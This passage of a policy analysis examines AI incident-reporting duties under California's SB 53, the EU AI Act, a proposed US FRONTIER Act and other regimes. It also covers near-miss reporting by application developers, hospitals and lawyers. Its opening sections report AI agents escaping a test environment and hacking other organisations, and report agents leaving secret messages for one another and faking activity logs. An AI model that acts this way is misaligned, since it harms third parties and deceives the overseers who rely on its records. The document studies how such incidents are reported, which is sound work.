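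At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told California legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He was clearly right about three of the four triggers. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but nobody died or suffered a bodily injury. No theft of the model weights had led to death or injury either. A cyberattack without human oversight can make a risk catastrophic, but the damage was far below $1 billion.

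The deception clause is harder to dismiss. The independent evaluator METR found that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, Mission Local reports. The test measured hacking ability and does not seem to have been designed to elicit deception of OpenAI, so the exception for evaluations probably would not apply. The clause would then be met if the agents' behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, which seems plausible given that hundreds of agents attacked another company while some falsified their records. Snow's comments came about two weeks before METR published its findings.

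The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This is true, but the breach was unusual because the company's own models carried out the attack. As of 30 November, Fischer and Presta still judged that no known escape had clearly met the three states' definition.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. OpenAI opposed that bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI has since called for SB 53 to be stronger. Newsom's spokesperson answered critics by saying SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve. However, the law's annual review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not the definition of a critical safety incident, which failed to cover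 the breach.

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. In California, adding near misses would matter more, because SB 53 already requires developers to state whether an incident involved internal use. The main obstacle to reporting this case under SB 53 was the level of harm.

### The argument over Europe's rules

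OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, of the breach. Lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta point out that the breach caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property, so it arguably was not a serious incident. Serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches under the Commission's guidelines, but the guidelines are not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

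For OpenAI, the stronger argument for reporting comes from the Code of Practice, which the company has signed. The Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a deadline for reporting them. A developer that had not signed could more easily rely on the Act's own definition. Oddly, companies that volunteer for the Code have a clearer duty to report than those that stay out.

A second dispute is whether the AI Act's research exemption covers the incident, since the agents escaped during a test of experimental models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may still apply to models a company never releases. If it doesn't, the EU's reporting duty does not cover some of the most capable systems, which are used only inside the companies that build them.

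This uncertainty has already affected the handling of a later security incident, known as RubyGems. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on it, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. An informal conversation may give officials the same facts as a formal report, but not a dated document that they can compare with other companies' reports.

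In October the Commission sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during testing. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations in the EU. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as an investigation, as do Fischer and Presta, who add that the AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient. In December, however, a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

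Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, summarises a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the research exemption. Legal experts had questioned that view in October. If the Commission proceeds on this basis, the case may establish whether developers must manage risks inside their laboratories, but it may not settle which incidents they must report.

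### Late notice to Australia

An OpenAI agent also breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

If the event met the trigger, a 72-hour deadline with the option to amend the report would address the delay, but the report still would not have reached the right people. Developers report to state officials under the three state laws and to European officials under Article 55. None of the four requires a developer to notify the organisation that its model attacked. Under the states' 24-hour rule for imminent danger, developers must choose an authority suited to the incident, but that rule would rarely cover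 a breach of a statistics portal, which seldom puts anyone's life at risk.

A regulator can use an incident report to look for patterns among developers, while a victim needs one to find out what the agent accessed and close off the way it got in. A duty to notify the affected organisation could have a much lower threshold than SB 53's, since the victim needs to know even if the attack did little damage.

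The public also had to wait, as Australia did, after Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Google took nearly two months to disclose the hacks. Fischer and Presta say that it did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

### What Washington has asked for

No general federal law requires American AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that other laws cover some of the consequences. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal information. A company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data leaked and no investor, consumer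 or regulated industry was affected.

The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information with one another about exploitable flaws, threats involving unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. These categories include hazards and near misses that the state laws do not cover, but it is unclear how much the companies use the agreement.

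The White House became more involved in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its model had submitted real visa applications. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any damage quickly. According to Hoefer, the task force used its first formal meeting to choose Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Pentagon, to work out how companies should report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the federal government. NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary guidance on control incidents and near misses the day after the meeting.

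"Immediately" is a stricter deadline than any state's, but no law backs it, so a company that reports late probably risks political trouble more than a fine. The demand also doesn't specify which incidents count. Even if it covers only events like the visa applications, it is broader than SB 53. If it covers every unexpected action by a model, developers will have to decide for themselves which ones the government wants reported.

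The federal process could replace the states' own. California may accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of a report to the state, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. Illinois has a similar rule but also requires the federal standard to include independent audits. A developer that chooses this route and then fails to meet the federal standard breaks state law, so even voluntary federal guidance could become enforceable.

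Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a broader proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced the breach of Hugging Face. It would require every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Three of the four types of incident would have to be reported even if they caused no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to elicit deception, and loss of control of a model.

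The bill would therefore cover the stolen weights in the earlier table. It would probably also cover the Hugging Face breach, but it does not define loss of control. A developer could argue that it never lost control of a model it was able to shut down, or that leaving a test environment for a few minutes is too minor to count. Depending on the definition, the government would receive either a handful of reports a year or one for every failed test environment.

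In return, the bill would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including the three laws discussed here. For near misses this looks like a good exchange, because the federal triggers are much broader. But the bill has no clause to restore the state laws if a court struck down the federal duties, so developers could end up with neither federal nor state duties. It also gives the Under Secretary no power to demand documents, and leaves most of the contents of a report to later regulations. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

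### China and the rest of the world

China's reporting rules, by contrast, cover content or conduct that breaks the law, even if it hurts nobody. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Providers must also act against users who use the service for illegal activities, and report them. A lawful but dangerous mistake, such as the methotrexate dose, is much harder to fit into these rules.

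A separate regulation on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, applies to network operators in general. For incidents above a severity threshold, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report and most other operators have four. If AI agents attacked a Chinese company and caused serious damage, the company would have to report within hours, whether or not it knew that AI was responsible. Because the duty falls on the operator of the damaged network, the authorities might hear from the victim well before they heard from the developer.

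Most countries have less than this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of advanced AI, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Fewer than 30% of the countries, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for "Risk incident reporting and near-miss sharing mechanisms", one of the assessment's 22 indicators. The indicator combines the two activities, so even fewer countries may have a working system for sharing near misses.

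## Extending reporting duties to application developers

Most AI reporting laws put the duty on the company that trained the model, which is often among the last to hear about an ordinary failure such as the methotrexate order. The company that built the pharmacy's assistant is in a better position to notice it. But a law that covered application developers would reach thousands of companies, many of them small, and most would see too few errors to recognise a pattern.

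### What each company can see

A model developer that runs its own model receives requests from every application that uses the model. The developer can estimate how many requests concern drug doses and compare answers between versions of the model, but it has little context for any single request. In the pharmacy case, it receives some text about a patient and returns a dose. It can't tell that the link to the hospital's records has dropped the word "weekly", and it doesn't find out that the pharmacist corrected the answer.

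The application developer knows which records and tools the assistant can use, and receives the hospital's complaints. If its logs include the dose the pharmacist approved, it can find every correction. But it sees only its own customers' errors, and may know little about the model. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) observe in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that this limited information makes some risks hard for it to identify or fix. They cite a study in which further training on harmless, widely used data accidentally weakened models' safety features.

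A model developer could learn more by storing its customers' conversations for longer and reading more of them. Williams and colleagues warn that this would threaten privacy. The conversations also wouldn't show what a user, such as a pharmacist, did with the model's answer.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, and its developer may be unable to see how it is used. Matias and Zhang give this as a reason to spread reporting along the whole deployment chain. They describe a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a worm, a program that copies itself from one device to the next. The worm ran its models locally, so no model developer would have had any traffic to monitor.

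### Sixty errors across thirty applications

Suppose the 10,000 prescriptions in the earlier example come from 30 applications of equal size, each built by a different company on the same foundation model. With the old version of the model, the applications make 20 errors in total, an average of 0.67 each. With the new version, they make 60, an average of two each.

Two errors at one company would not stand out, because even with the old version an application has about a 14% chance of making two or more, so about four of the 30 companies would see that many. With the new version, about four companies would see no errors at all. A company that waited for three errors before investigating would miss the change about two times in three. The rise in the combined total from 20 to 60 is unmistakable, because chance would typically move a total of 20 by only four or five.

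Nobody in the example can do this addition alone. The model developer has all 10,000 requests but none of the corrections, while each application developer has only the corrections from its own 333 or so prescriptions.

Combining the reports would also help locate the fault. If errors rise in all 30 applications on the day the model changes, the model is the likely cause. If one application accounts for 40 of the 60 errors, its developer should check its own software first, and could have noticed the problem on its own.

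Even if reporting habits stay the same, the combined total can still mislead, because a raw count also depends on how much people use a system, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. If hospitals had tripled their use of the 30 applications, 60 errors would mean the error rate had not changed. The model developer can help by counting requests.

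Incomplete reporting matters less if it stays steady, which is partly why Mengesha and colleagues estimate trends. If only six of the 30 companies ever reported, their expected total would still rise from 4 errors under the old version to 12 under the new one, and the old version would produce 12 or more only about once in a thousand periods. But if the six began reporting only after the new version came out, there would be no baseline for comparison.

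### When the EU's rules cover an application

Under the EU's AI Act, a "provider" is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The pharmacy's application developer is therefore the provider of the assistant, even though another company trained the model. Under Article 25, a company also becomes a provider if it puts its name on somebody else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A recruitment agency that set up a general chatbot to rank job applicants could become a provider this way.

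*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires only providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. They must report to the authority in the country where the incident happened, as soon as they establish that the system caused it or probably did. They have at most 15 days after learning of the incident, or ten if someone died and two if it seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete.

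The provider must then investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An application developer can't guarantee by itself that the system will stay unchanged, because the model developer may replace the model.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act would do little to help the pharmacy. If the assistant is a medical device, the Act requires its provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights, and a death falls under the EU's separate rules on medical devices. The duty is broader for other high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but it doesn't cover near misses, and neither does the Act's duty on model developers.

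Providers also probably have nothing to report under Article 73 yet, because no system is legally high-risk until the European Union's classification rules apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. It did not postpone Article 73 itself, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

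Some applications may stay exempt for longer. If a high-risk system is already on the market on those dates, the Act will cover it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Replacing the foundation model might count as a significant change, in which case most applications would not stay exempt for long.

The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025, and the Commission published a draft and a reporting template that September. According to Latham & Watkins, the draft clarifies what makes an incident serious, what each party must do, and how the duty fits with other EU reporting laws. An incident counts if the system directly or indirectly led to the harm, so application developers especially need to know what "indirectly" covers. Many applications only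 give advice, and a person makes the final decision. If a wrong suggestion followed by a careless approval did not count as indirectly leading to harm, few such applications would have a serious incident.

The July 2026 regulation also covers information sharing between companies. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. If one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should use its system that way. Authorities will be able to fine companies that break either rule.

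Under these rules, the model developer gives information to the application developer. The rules don't require the application developer to tell the model developer what went wrong, although a model developer that never hears about an incident can't report it to the AI Office.

Reports about the same model may also go to different bodies. A model developer that sells its own recruitment software must report serious incidents to the AI Office, while an independent company that builds recruitment software on the same model reports to a national authority. Mengesha and colleagues complain that nobody has a mandate to combine the reports that reach different parts of the EU system. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, so the Commission should eventually have the reports it needs to find a pattern. Someone at the Commission would still have to look for one,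 and the reports would have to name the model and its version.

### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 that applied to companies developing or using high-risk systems, not just to developers of the largest models. As part of its rules against algorithmic discrimination, it would have required companies to notify the state's attorney general about those systems. After two years of delays and a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI, the state replaced it with SB 26-189 in May 2026. The new law does not require these notices, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

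SB 26-189 covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, insurance and health care. Developers must give deployers documentation of known limitations and harmful uses, and tell them within a reasonable time about material updates that may affect a tool's performance. Such notice would be useful if a new version of the model tripled an application's errors. But the law exempts most health-care organisations and medical devices, so it would not help the pharmacy. It also excludes developers who don't know that someone has built their component into a covered tool, and model developers often won't know.

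National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) confirmed in July that the law would take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine had warned in May that x.AI's suit could delay it. Either way, Colorado will not require anyone to report application failures to the state.

### Four routes for one report

A legislature that wanted such reports could choose among four designs. The table shows what would happen to the same report under each one. In this example, the pharmacy's application developer has found two wrong doses in its logs, and 29 other companies use the same model.

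| Design | Who gets the report | Who can find all 60 errors | Who warns the other 29 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct duty to report to a regulator | Regulator | Regulator, if every report names the model and version | Regulator, or the model developer at its request |
| Duty to notify the model developer | Model developer | Model developer | Model developer, if it chooses |
| Contract terms | Usually the model developer | Model developer, if most of its contracts require reports | Model developer, if the contracts require it |
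| Model developer's duty to open a channel and warn customers | Model developer, if the application developer decides to report | Model developer, from the share that report | Model developer, by law |

A direct duty gives the facts to someone with no commercial interest in hiding them. The best-known precedent in AI is a 2021 order from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, which required manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems and some driver-assistance systems. A crash is easy to recognise, the number of companies is limited, and NHTSA already employs people who understand cars. But the order covered only crashes, so companies did not have to report near misses, such as a safety driver taking the wheel in time to prevent a crash. NHTSA also warned that the totals were not adjusted for how far each company's cars had driven, so they could not be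 used to rank companies by safety.

Application developers are much more numerous and varied than carmakers. According to Williams and colleagues, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets companies use and modify OpenAI's models, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 late that year. If each of those 18,000 filed two reports a year, a regulator would receive 36,000, less than a third of the number that NASA's aviation system handles, so the volume looks manageable. Finding the expertise would be harder, because NASA's analysts all work on aviation, while an AI regulator would need people who understand prescriptions, loans, job applications and whatever else companies use AI for.

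If application developers had to notify the model developer, their reports would reach a company that can examine the model. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets a close precedent. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a security flaw in a component of its product must tell whoever makes or maintains that component, even if it is open-source software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report to the authorities any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe security incident, as the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page explains. The law covers the security of digital products, including AI systems, but not other kinds of failure, such as a wrong dose that has nothing to do with a security flaw.

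The model developer may not welcome reports from application developers, since each one could trigger a deadline for the model developer to report to a regulator. The application developer may also hesitate, because its report might reveal that it broke the model developer's terms and because the model developer may sell a competing product. If the model has open weights, its developer can publish a corrected version but can't fix the copies people have already downloaded, and often doesn't know who has them.

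Contracts can impose reporting duties without a new law, and can cover details that a statute would leave out, such as how long the model developer must keep an old version available for investigation. These terms would fit naturally in the written agreements that the AI Act requires. But the stronger party usually writes the contract, and a small application developer can't negotiate much with a large model developer. Contracts can also discourage reports by making the application developer pay for any harm. Colorado's new law limits this for discrimination claims by voiding terms that would make one party pay for the other's misconduct. Hospitals and patients aren't parties to the contract between the two developers, so they usually can't read or enforce it.

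The remaining design regulates only model developers, who would have to give application developers an easy way to report and warn all their customers when the reports revealed a fault. Williams and colleagues recommend something similar as voluntary guidance, in which model developers encourage reports and label versions clearly, and application developers modify only models whose developers accept incident reports. As in the earlier calculation, reports from six of the 30 companies would be enough to reveal the new version's fault. The model developer would then warn the other 24, even though they had reported nothing.

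This design depends on people volunteering reports. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, treats near misses similarly. It requires organisations to report significant incidents but lets them report near misses voluntarily, and a voluntary report can't subject them to additional obligations. This protection does not stop an injured customer from using the report in court.

For near misses, the best approach is probably to require application developers to send simple counts to the model developer, and to require the model developer to investigate unusual increases and warn its customers. Reports of serious harm should also go directly to a regulator, since a model developer may prefer not to find that its own model caused a death. For open-weight models, the counts need a different recipient, because the developers may have no customers to warn and no staff to read reports. A regulator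 or an independent body could receive them for the most widely used open-weight models.

### How much to ask of application developers

Williams and colleagues are wary of regulating application developers directly. They expect the cost of compliance to fall hardest on small companies, some of which might leave the market or ignore the rules. They also doubt that regulators could monitor so many companies. They would start with voluntary guidance and rules for model developers, then watch for harm from modified models. If the harm continued, they would regulate some of the companies that modify them.

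Their proposed test for direct regulation would not cover the pharmacy's assistant. It depends on whether the original model is already regulated, and whether the company knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or has other reason to believe its changes created an unacceptable risk. This is sensible for a company that removes a model's refusal to discuss chemical weapons, but the pharmacy's application developer only connected a model to patient records and gave it instructions. The proposal also excludes companies that use a model without modifying it, although the model's errors can harm their customers just as easily.

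The plan to wait for evidence of harm also has a weakness, which is that without incident reports, regulators could wait indefinitely for evidence that nobody is collecting. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modified model had caused harm, and suggest this may be because it is so hard to prove that the modification was responsible. Regulators without incident reports would have the same difficulty, and a light reporting duty would help to supply the evidence they need. Williams and colleagues list incident reporting among the duties a law could impose on these companies, and accept that light duties such as registration could help a regulator decide whether it needs stricter ones.

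Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raised a more general objection, telling Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would burden developers and deployers and might not produce much useful information. He also warned that reporting could lead to lawsuits, and said he would prefer to focus on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities.

Thierer's point about burden is strong if every near miss requires a written account, because staff at the 30 companies in the pooling example would write 60 accounts of much the same error. It is weaker if each company sends only a monthly line of data with the model version, the number of prescriptions and the number of doses that pharmacists changed. Software could produce this from the logs, and the model developer could ask for details only when the total rose. Matias and Zhang also want infrastructure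 that makes reporting cheaper. Thierer's narrower alternative would save more work, but it would exclude ordinary dosing errors no matter how many there were.

Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, replied that a well-designed system reduces the risk of litigation. A company that took part, learned from other companies' incidents and made improvements would have evidence that it acted reasonably. This is a good argument only for companies that fix the faults they report.

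A law can also reduce the burden by leaving out applications that are unlikely to hurt anyone. Matias and Zhang argue against deciding this by the computing power used to train a model, since that is a poor guide to what an agent can do. They would consider how autonomous a system is, where people use it and which tools it can control. The pharmacy's assistant has little autonomy, but it helps choose drugs for patients, so the law should cover it. The law probably should not cover an assistant that suggests recipes, even if it uses the same model.

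### When a rule for one company lets another do less

A different reason for caution is that a weak safety rule applying only to the application developer can make the product less safe than no rule at all. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari found this using a mathematical model of one company that makes a general-purpose AI model and another that adapts it for a particular market. Each company decides how much to invest in safety and performance, and a regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both. Laufer describes the results in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, published in Fast Company Middle East.

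Here "weak" means that the minimum is no higher than the level of safety the companies would have reached without it. Such a rule can still reduce safety. Suppose that safety is the sum of the two companies' efforts. Without a rule, the model developer contributes six units and the application developer four, for a total of ten. A new law then requires finished applications to reach nine. The model developer now knows that the application developer must make up any shortfall, which it could not count on before the law, so it cuts its own contribution to three. The application developer raises its contribution to six to meet the legal minimum, and the total falls to nine.

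The remedy in Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's model is to set suitable requirements for both companies, so that each can invest knowing the other must too. In some of the cases they studied, this made products safer and better and raised both companies' profits.

The result concerns investment in safety, and Laufer notes that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. If application developers had to find and report faults to a regulator, a model developer might test new versions less carefully and wait for complaints. But if the reports also went to the model developer, it would find it harder to claim it didn't know about the faults, and might test more. This is another reason to give the model developer a duty to investigate and warn its customers, rather than rely on application developers alone.

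### Small companies

Legislators often exempt small companies to spare them the burden. When a shared model causes the near misses, this loses little information. Suppose the law exempts 20 of the 30 companies in the pooling example. The remaining ten would together average about seven errors with the old version and 20 with the new one, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

The exemption does much more harm if the fault lies in a small company's own software. A company with five employees can sell an assistant to 50 hospitals, so the number of employees is a poor guide to how many patients an application can harm. If the assistant's link to the hospitals' records drops the word "weekly", none of the other companies will see the error.

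Most of the AI Act's duties still apply to small companies, but their fines are limited. For many breaches, small and medium-sized companies pay at most €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower, while for larger companies the limit is whichever is higher. The July 2026 regulation extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as companies with under 750 staff and up to €150 million in turnover. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million that withheld information it owed under Article 25 would therefore be fined at most €3 million instead of €15 million.

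Of the two cybersecurity laws, NIS2 leaves out most small companies, while the Cyber Resilience Act requires them to report but exempts them from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline for a first warning. The Cyber Resilience Act's approach seems better for serious harm from AI applications. Each of the 30 companies would expect only 0.02 harms in the period even with the new version of the model, so most would go years without having to file a report. They would still have to learn the rules and keep logs, but a company that sells software for choosing drug doses should be keeping logs anyway.

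A threshold based on use would make more sense for near-miss counts than one based on number of staff. A company could start sending monthly figures once its assistant handled, say, 1,000 prescriptions a month. Below that level, its figures would add little to the total, and the company could still report anything alarming through the model developer's open channel.

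## What professional end users can see and should report

An application developer's logs can show that pharmacists changed 60 doses, but not what made a pharmacist suspicious or how close a patient came to harm. Often only the pharmacist knows that, and after a near miss nobody else has a reason to ask. The patient who nearly took methotrexate every day goes home with the right instructions and has nothing to complain about.

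A lawyer's near miss can leave even less evidence. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for cases that support an argument, looks one up, finds that it doesn't exist and deletes it from the draft. The court never sees the false citation and the client loses nothing. The chatbot's developer may have stored the conversation, but nothing in it shows that the answer was wrong, because the lawyer deleted the citation in a word processor. The law firm may not know about the error either. Sidhu and colleagues note that deployers can't always monitor the context that users give a system.

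### The employer's duty under Article 26(5)

The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, defines a deployer as a person or organisation "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. The deployer of the pharmacy's assistant is therefore the hospital, not the pharmacist it employs. A lawyer who practises alone is both deployer and end user. Who the deployer is becomes less clear when a pharmacist uses a private chatbot account at work, and the hospital can't report the failures of a system it doesn't know about.

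Article 26(5) requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them according to the provider's instructions for use. The table lists what the hospital must then do, based on the European Commission's *Article 26*.

| What the hospital finds | Whom it must tell | How soon | What else it must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information relevant to the provider's own monitoring | Provider | No deadline | Nothing |
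| Reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions | Provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority | Without undue delay | Stop using the system |
| A serious incident | Provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately | Take on the provider's reporting duty if it can't reach the provider |

A single corrected dose belongs in the first row, where the hospital has to tell the provider only "where relevant". The second row could cover a run of near misses, because a system can present a risk before it hurts anyone. Twelve corrections in 2,000 prescriptions instead of the usual four might be enough. But the provider could reply that its instructions tell pharmacists to check every dose, so the assistant is safe when staff follow them. Under the second row, the hospital would also have to switch the assistant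 off, which gives it a strong reason to treat each correction as routine. Hospitals would probably report more if they had to report an unusual rise but could keep using the system with extra checks.

According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 defines "immediately" for serious incidents as within 24 hours, and a provider that doesn't answer in that time counts as one the hospital can't reach. Under the draft, an AI output can contribute to an incident through a human decision, so the rule would still cover a poisoning that followed a pharmacist's careless approval. Serious harm includes needing treatment to prevent a life-threatening illness. If a patient took methotrexate daily for several days and recovered only because doctors gave an antidote, the hospital would probably have a serious incident to report.

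None of this applies yet. Article 26 takes effect on the same postponed dates as the other high-risk rules, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. If the hospital's assistant is a medical device, the hospital would have no duty under it before August 2028. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025) reports in its October 2026 update that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published.

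Article 26 places no reporting duty on the pharmacist. It requires the hospital to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't require those people to report anything, and it doesn't protect them if they do. The hospital must also keep the system logs it controls for at least six months, but the application developer may hold the useful ones.

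### Guidance for American hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which works with hospitals, technology companies and patient groups, announced voluntary guidance on 17 September 2025 (CHAI, 2025). In *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, they advise hospitals to treat an AI system's part in a near miss or a harm like any other patient safety event. Hospitals should record it in their own incident system and, where appropriate, send the details to an independent body such as a Patient Safety Organization, without identifying the patient or the hospital. The examples include unsafe recommendations, which would cover the methotrexate order, and a large drop in performance after an update.

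The application developer might not hear about the order. The guidance's separate section on monitoring recommends a process for reporting adverse events or "ongoing errors" to hospital leaders and vendors "as appropriate". A hospital could reasonably decide that one corrected dose is not an ongoing error. The guidance does not mention telling the foundation model's developer, with whom the hospital usually has no contract. An independent body could warn other hospitals about the missing "weekly", but it couldn't repair the software.

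The Joint Commission and CHAI prefer voluntary reporting because they think regulation could hold back useful innovation. They also want hospitals to use existing reporting systems where possible, which saves work, but those systems miss much of the harm to patients. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a summary in the medical journal JAMA, also lists AI reporting as voluntary. According to a headline beside AHA's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*, the FDA has asked for comments on a discussion paper about regulating generative AI, but a discussion paper creates no duty to report.

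### Correcting the record in court

Lawyers have a stricter personal duty. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3, which most states have adopted in some form, forbids lawyers from knowingly making false statements to a court and requires them to correct any important false statements they have already made. The association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, applies existing professional rules to generative AI. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the opinion tells managers to set clear policies on AI use and says that the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task.

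Courts are more lenient with lawyers who admit their errors. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, a US appeals court told lawyers who discover an error to alert the court and opposing counsel immediately and "disclose its source". It fined the lawyers in the case $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months, but said a lighter penalty might have been enough if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they corrected their filing. A Colorado lawyer who noticed false citations before a hearing, said nothing and blamed an intern received a suspension of a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. This leniency is a little like a safe harbour, but it isn't guaranteed.

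These duties protect the court and the other side. They don't require anyone to report the error to the company that made the AI. They also don't apply if the lawyer deletes a false citation before filing, because the lawyer has made no false statement to correct.

### 2,334 cases and the missing tool names

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A case normally qualifies only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on the invented material (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). Most cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in October.

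An AI company would learn very little about its own product from those entries. In 466 of the 587, or 79%, the database lists the tool as "implied" or "unidentified". Only 117 entries name a tool, most often ChatGPT, though some name products sold specifically to lawyers.

The number of cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, a pace that would give about 200 for the quarter, although Charlotin may still find more from recent months. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. That is plausible, but the figures would also fall if AI invented as many citations as before and lawyers caught more of them before filing. Free checking tools now exist, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule that makes filers verify that the authorities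 they cite exist. Only a count of the citations that lawyers deleted could distinguish between the two explanations. That count would still omit the arguments that Hicks describes as quietly hurting the client, because they contain no fake case to look up.

### Why users may not report

People sometimes don't know that they have used AI. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) relays a *Guardian* report that a senior British prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI response to an ordinary internet search. A pharmacist may likewise mistake an AI-suggested dose for a fixed rule in the hospital's software. Labelling every AI suggestion on the screen would help.

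Even users who know AI was involved often can't tell its mistakes from human ones. The pharmacist may wonder whether a colleague typed the order wrongly. In *State v. Smith*, decided in December 2026, a Nebraska lawyer could not explain two fictitious citations and denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court did not establish where the citations came from, but a commercial tracker still listed the case as an AI incident, according to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026). A report form should therefore ask users what happened and leave the cause to someone who can examine the system.

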